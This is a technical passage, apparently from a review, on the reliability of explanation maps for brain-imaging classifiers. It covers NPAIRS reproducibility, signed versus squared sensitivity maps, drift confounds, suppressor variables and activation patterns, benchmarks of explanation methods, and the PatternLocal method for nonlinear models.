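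With four separate conditions, the signed maps were easy to read. One map averaged the derivatives of "left" over the scans labelled "right". To make a "right" scan look more like "left", the signal has to rise in the right visual cortex and fall in the left, as expected from the anatomy. With mixed classes, the same procedure averages over scans that would have to change in opposite ways. A "left" scan becomes more like "both" when activity rises in the left visual cortex, and a "right" scan does so when activity rises in the right. When these derivatives cancel, the shared pattern shrinks but the noise remains, which is presumably why *r* fell to 0.36.

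To fix this, Rasmussen and colleagues sorted the scans of each class into clusters before averaging. They combined each scan with its own gradient, so that two scans would fall in the same cluster only if both the scans and their gradients were similar. They reduced the combined data to two principal components, fitted a mixture of normal distributions and used held-out scans to choose the number of clusters. They then made a signed map for each cluster, weighting each scan by its probability of belonging to that cluster.

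The procedure found two clusters in each mixed class, and they matched the hidden conditions almost perfectly. In one cluster, "right" scans had an average weight of 0.986 and "left" scans 0.004. In another, the weights were 0.999 for "both" and zero for "blank". The signed maps from these clusters resembled the maps from the four-condition task, although the classifier was trained with only two labels.

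In the mixed-class column of the table, the classifier and its predictions stay the same, but *r* ranges from 0.36 to 0.81 depending on how the gradients are summarized. A low *r* therefore need not mean that the model itself is unstable. Hansen and Rieger make a related distinction between uncertainty from competing explanation methods and uncertainty from noise and limited data. NPAIRS measures the second kind of uncertainty for a chosen kind of map, but does not determine which kind of map to use.

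The squared maps had some advantages in this comparison. Rasmussen and colleagues chose the settings that brought the model closest to *p* = 1 and *r* = 1. They calculated *r* from the overall squared map, so this choice favoured that map over the signed ones. Squaring also makes noise positive, so if the gradients are noisier in some parts of the brain, those parts will look important in both halves of the data and may raise *r* without any signal. The published maps show the top 10% of voxels by absolute value, so they would highlight 10% of the brain even for a model trained on random labels.

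Clustering did not restore all the reproducibility that the signed maps had in the four-condition task. Fewer scans per map cannot explain the shortfall, because each cluster contained roughly one condition's scans in both cases. The test also favored clustering, because the classes were artificial and their hidden structure was known in advance. Rasmussen and colleagues call the choice of two principal components heuristic. In a study of patients, for example, nobody would know how many kinds of scan a class contained, or whether they formed separate clusters.

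Zhang, Treder and colleagues (2024) raise a more general objection to the 2011 method in *Explaining the predictions of kernel SVM models for neuroimaging data analysis*. They argue that with many input variables, sensitivities may become unstable and differ very little from one variable to the next. An *r* of 0.81 across 75,257 voxels shows that this does not always happen. But the scans had been smoothed over 8 mm, which makes neighbouring voxels nearly interchangeable, so there were far fewer independent inputs than voxels.

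### One map per experiment or one per scan

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) did not average over data points. They explained each prediction with the gradient of the class probability at that data point, including its signs. Their main application was drug discovery, where a chemist wants to know how to modify a particular compound to make it less toxic, and an average over thousands of other compounds would not help much.

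Their example using the standard iris data set, which has 150 flowers from three species, shows how averaging gradients can lose information. The classifier had to separate *Iris versicolor* from a class combining the other two species. *Iris setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor* and *Iris virginica* has larger ones, so the gradients for these two species point in opposite directions. A signed average over both would largely cancel. A squared average would show that petal size matters, but not that the combined class contains both flowers with smaller petals than *versicolor* and flowers with larger ones.

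Single-point gradients can also be misleading away from the training data. As a point moves further from the data, all the Gaussian similarities approach zero and the output of a support vector machine flattens out. Baehrens and colleagues note that the gradient can point towards the wrong class as this happens, so they differentiate an estimated probability instead of the raw output. For a classifier without usable probabilities, they fit a smooth substitute that imitates its decisions and differentiate that. The explanation then describes the substitute, and its accuracy for the original classifier depends on how closely the two match.

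Neuroscientists usually want to know which regions distinguish the conditions in general, and 288 separate maps from six people would be hard to use. The clustered maps are a compromise that gives a few signed images per class. NPAIRS could in principle also test single-scan maps, by computing the gradient at the same scan from both half-data models and correlating the two images. But with only two halves, other scans from the same person would be in one model's training data and not the other's, so a fair test would need a third group of people whose scans were not used to train either model.

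## What accurate prediction and a reproducible map do not establish

When prediction and reproducibility conflict, a researcher may have to choose between two different maps. Strother, La Conte and colleagues (2004) encountered this problem in *Optimizing the fMRI data-processing pipeline using prediction and reproducibility performance metrics*, using scans of 16 people who squeezed a force sensor between the right thumb and forefinger. Rest alternated with squeezing at five levels of force, from 200 to 1,000 grams. The researchers tried 1,680 pipelines (168 kinds of preprocessing, each with ten settings for the number of principal components) and used fifty random splits of the participants into two groups of eight.

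The analysis used a multi-class version of Fisher's discriminant. One of its maps separated squeezing from rest, and another followed the amount of force. Reproducibility was highest with 50 components for the squeezing map and 100 for the force map, while prediction was best with about 200. The number of components visibly changed both maps. With 100 components, the force map had a streak across the fluid-filled lateral ventricles and a very weak response in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand. With 200, the streak disappeared and the motor cortex showed up clearly. The streak had appeared in both halves of the data, so it had raised the reproducibility of the worse map.

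Strother and colleagues had introduced the two scores to stop people from picking the map that looks right, because that habit favours what the field already believes. Judging by appearance, most neuroscientists would pick the map with 200 components. Strother and colleagues left the conflict unresolved and suggested looking for a consensus between the two maps.

The force map was reproducible, but even the best models could barely tell the five force levels apart, with *p* only slightly above the 0.2 expected from guessing. The researchers suggest that a stable network of regions may respond differently from person to person or run to run, which would make it hard to predict the force for new people.

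Rasmussen, Madsen and colleagues (2012), in *Model sparsity and brain pattern interpretation of classification models in neuroimaging*, found a similar conflict when they varied two kinds of penalty on a model's weights, one that shrinks all the weights and one that sets many of them to zero. With either kind, a researcher who maximized accuracy alone could miss known parts of brain networks. With the penalty that produces zeros, this can happen when two regions carry the same information about the task. The model can predict well from one region, and the other drops out of the map.

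### A drift that raised both scores

In the 2004 study, both scores could also reflect something unrelated to force. The model had to distinguish eleven classes because the researchers labeled each of the six rest periods in a run separately. These periods differed only in when they occurred, but the model could partly tell them apart because the signal drifted over time in a similar way across people. The drift produced its own maps, which were as reproducible as the force map that emerged later. It also raised *p*, which fell when the researchers filtered out the drift.

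The drift was also confounded with the force levels. Each level occurred once per run, in shuffled order, and two runs per person were too few to separate the effects of force and time.

To decide how much drift to remove, Strother and colleagues had to assume that the average signal is the same in every rest period. If so, a model should identify which of the six periods a rest scan comes from no better than chance, a probability of about 0.167. They chose a filter that brought the rest scans to roughly this level, which produced a force map without the drift. They acknowledge that the assumption could hide real changes in the brain over time. For example, a person may tire or learn during the session, and the filter would remove some of that change too.

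The same paper describes *r* as a biased measure because it "inherits" any biases of the model that produced the maps. Suppose that true activity makes up 30% of the variance in each map, an unrelated artefact common to both halves makes up another 30%, and independent noise makes up the remaining 40%. Then *r* is 0.6 and the signal-to-noise ratio is 1.7, the same values as if true activity made up 60%. More splits of the same data would only make the estimate of 0.6 more precise.

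### Voxels that help without carrying signal

Drift is a fault in the data, and a careful researcher can look for it. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe a problem that arises even when the model is the best possible one for the data. Suppose that one voxel measures the signal of interest *s* plus a disturbance *d*, such as the heartbeat, and another voxel measures only the disturbance:

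*x*₁ = *s* + *d*, *x*₂ = *d*.

The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ recovers *s* exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). A sensitivity map of this linear model shows the squared weights, which are both 1, so it marks the two voxels equally. But *x*₂ contains no information about the task. It is a suppressor variable, meaning that the model uses it only to cancel the noise in *x*₁.

Head motion can play the same role in studies that predict test scores from the connections between brain regions. *Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health* gives an example in which one connection reflects the score minus motion and another reflects motion alone. A model that adds the two predicts the score perfectly, but its equal weights wrongly suggest that both connections are related to the score.

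To find where the signal is, Haufe and colleagues multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the data. If *s* has variance 1 and *d* is independent of it with variance 4, then *x*₁ has variance 5, *x*₂ has variance 4, and their covariance is 4. The product is

[[5, 4], [4, 4]] × (1, −1) = (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0).

They call this an activation pattern. Each entry is the covariance between one voxel and the model's output, which here is *s*. The entry for *x*₂ is zero because *x*₂ does not covary with *s*.

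A suppressor can even have a larger weight than the informative channel. In another of their examples, one channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the label and the other 0.04. The best linear combination has a correlation of 0.92, and it gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. A map of squared weights would therefore show the uninformative channel as four times as important. Standardizing the channels first would still leave it with about a fifth of the informative channel's value.

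Split-half resampling does not expose the error. Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 data sets on a square grid of 64 channels, with the task signal in the two left-hand corners and a stronger disturbance in the two upper corners. All the classifiers put large weights in the upper right corner, where there was no task signal, and these weights were highly stable across the data sets. The disturbance always had the same layout, so the models needed the same correction each time, and NPAIRS would have counted that correction towards *r*. The classifiers' weights had correlations of 0.44 to 0.76 with the true pattern, depending on the penalty, while the activation patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99.

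### What the model uses and where the signal is

The sensitivity map in the two-voxel example has fidelity, meaning that it correctly represents what the model does. The model does use *x*₂, and its predictions would get worse if that measurement failed. The map is wrong only if it is read as showing where in the brain the signal is. Haufe and colleagues contrast a brain-computer interface, which mainly has to decode accurately, with a surgeon who has to decide where to cut. An engineer repairing the interface would want to know that the model uses *x*₂, but the map could badly mislead the surgeon.

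Confusing the two questions also causes trouble when experts use explanations to check a model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that suppressors often won't match what an expert expects. The expert might then reject a sound model for relying on an irrelevant region. A suppressor's large effect on the model's output also doesn't mean that changing the suppressor would affect the person's task or illness.

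Activation patterns also have limits. For Fisher's discriminant, multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix gives the difference between the two class averages at each voxel, apart from a scale factor. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that in this case the pattern shows nothing beyond a voxel-by-voxel analysis. The model may predict better because it uses all voxels together, but the map doesn't show that advantage. The equivalence is only approximate for models with a penalty on the weights.

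A pattern can also be wrong if the model is poor. In *Multi-Task Learning for Interpretation of Brain Decoding Models*, Kia, Vega-Pons and colleagues trained classifiers to tell from magnetic recordings of the brain whether a person was looking at a face or a scrambled image. One classifier's patterns showed activity before the picture appeared, which cannot be a response to the picture. Kia and colleagues suspected that the model had overfitted. Haufe and colleagues had warned that noise left in a model's output will show up in its pattern, and they recommend using the model's accuracy on new data to decide whether to interpret the pattern.

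Patterns seem to be more reproducible than weights. In *Generative discriminative models for multivariate inference and statistical mapping in medical imaging*, Varol, Sotiras and colleagues (2018) compared the two on scans of 187 people with Alzheimer's disease and 228 without, and found the patterns more reproducible than the weights of a penalized linear model. The patterns showed widespread tissue loss in the temporal lobe, while the weights looked like speckle almost everywhere outside the hippocampus. More reproducible patterns are useful for finding the effects of the disease. But a researcher who chose between the maps by *r* would pick the patterns even if they wanted to know what the model relied on, which the weights show.

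### When explanations disagree

Hansen and Rieger accept the distinction between weights and patterns, and cite it as evidence that even simple linear models can be hard to interpret. They want researchers in explainable AI to learn from older work on expert systems and brain imaging. They take the requirement of fidelity from a 1993 review of expert systems, and ask of it whether a satisfactory explanation exists and whether it is the only one. They think current research concentrates on existence, by looking for explanation methods, but that uniqueness is just as important.

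They draw on the brain-mapping work to address uniqueness. They recommend resampling, as in NPAIRS, for differences caused by noise and limited data, and suggest a consensus map for differences between methods. Hansen, Strother and others published a procedure in 2001 that puts the maps on a common scale and then averages them.

Averaging reduces errors that differ between methods, but not errors that all the methods share. Several gradient-based maps would all mark the suppressor *x*₂, so their average would too. In the 2004 study, a consensus of the two force maps would have weakened the streak across the ventricles without removing it.

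### Tests with a known answer

Different explanation methods can give opposite results for the same network. In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) applied several methods to a neural network that estimates a person's age from a brain scan. Two methods indicated that the network relied more on the ventricles in people with multiple sclerosis than in healthy people, and two others indicated that it relied on them less.

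To find out which methods to trust, Siegel and colleagues built prediction tasks with known answers from 45,760 people's structural brain scans, which show anatomy rather than activity. In the simplest tasks, a network predicted one anatomical measurement, such as the volume of the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain. The network could estimate this volume from the size of other regions, so the researchers subtracted the part that other measurements predicted and used the remainder as the target. When they blanked out the caudate in the scans, the network could barely predict the remainder.

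They also combined measurements from separate regions into "artificial diseases" and had networks predict the amount of white-matter damage. They had a map of each person's lesions for the white-matter task, but for age they could only compare the explanations with published findings on how the brain changes.

Two of the most popular methods did badly. GradCAM, which builds its map from a late layer of the network, often failed to find the right region. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer, marked large areas outside that region with standard settings. SmoothGrad was accurate throughout. It averages the gradients from many copies of a scan with random noise added, so it is closely related to the sensitivity map. On ordinary photographs, however, SmoothGrad did worse than the other two.

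The networks did not always classify well. They identified the artificial diseases with 80% to 83% accuracy, but there were about three healthy people for every patient, so always answering "healthy" would have been about 75% accurate.

Blanking out a region shows that the region contains the signal, but not that the network ignores the rest of the brain. In the two-voxel example, removing *x*₁ also destroys the prediction, although the full model uses *x*₂. The researchers' correction could even create suppressors. If the target is the caudate's volume minus what other regions predict, a network can use those regions to do the subtraction. A faithful explanation would mark them, which the test would count as an error. Siegel and colleagues warn that faithful methods may highlight suppressors. The effect was probably small in these networks, however. SmoothGrad's gradients were concentrated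 in the target regions, which suggests that the output responded little to the rest of the brain.

### Suppressors in nonlinear models

Hansen has since worked with Haufe on the suppressor problem. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend activation patterns to nonlinear models with a method called PatternLocal. Their main example adds a suppressor to the "exclusive or" problem. There are three inputs,

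*x*₁ = *s*₁ + *d*, *x*₂ = *s*₂ − *d*, *x*₃ = *d*,

and the label is the sign of *s*₁*s*₂. A model with the output (*x*₁ − *x*₃)(*x*₂ + *x*₃) removes the disturbance and classifies perfectly. Its gradient works out as (*s*₂, *s*₁, *s*₁ − *s*₂). For a scan with *s*₁ = 2 and *s*₂ = −1, this is (−1, 2, 3), so the suppressor has the largest value. Averaging over scans doesn't help. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are independent with mean zero and variance one, the squared sensitivity map has the values 1, 1 and 2.

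PatternLocal starts from a linear approximation of the model around one scan, such as the gradient. It then calculates how each input covaries with the approximation's output across the training scans, giving more weight to scans similar to the one being explained. For the scan above, the approximation is −*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + 3*x*₃, apart from a constant. This equals −*s*₁ + 2*s*₂, because the disturbance cancels. The covariances with the three inputs are −1, 2 and 0, so the suppressor's value in the explanation is zero.

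The zero is exact if the inputs have the same covariance among the weighted scans as in the whole data set. If only extremely similar scans counted, the inputs would vary about equally in every direction, and the result would again be the gradient. The neighbourhood must therefore be small enough for the linear approximation to hold but large enough to show how the noise is correlated.

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on synthetic images with shapes hidden in noise. It clearly beat the other explanation methods in the nonlinear tasks, although simple edge detectors matched or beat it when the shapes moved and rotated against correlated noise. However, they tuned the methods on images for which they knew the correct explanation, and nobody has that for a real brain scan. PatternLocal also had more settings to tune than any other method in the comparison.

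The results were mixed on brain images with artificial lesions. One error measure was how far the importance in a map would have to move to match the lesions. Over whole images, PatternLocal's error was 0.166 and the plain gradients' was 0.124. When the researchers counted only areas with an importance above 0.9, PatternLocal's error fell to 0.102 and the gradients' rose to 0.171. Even then, about 83% of the importance in PatternLocal's maps lay outside the lesions, roughly the same as for plain gradients, partly because PatternLocal scored whole patches of the image in this test and the patches did not follow the lesions' outlines.
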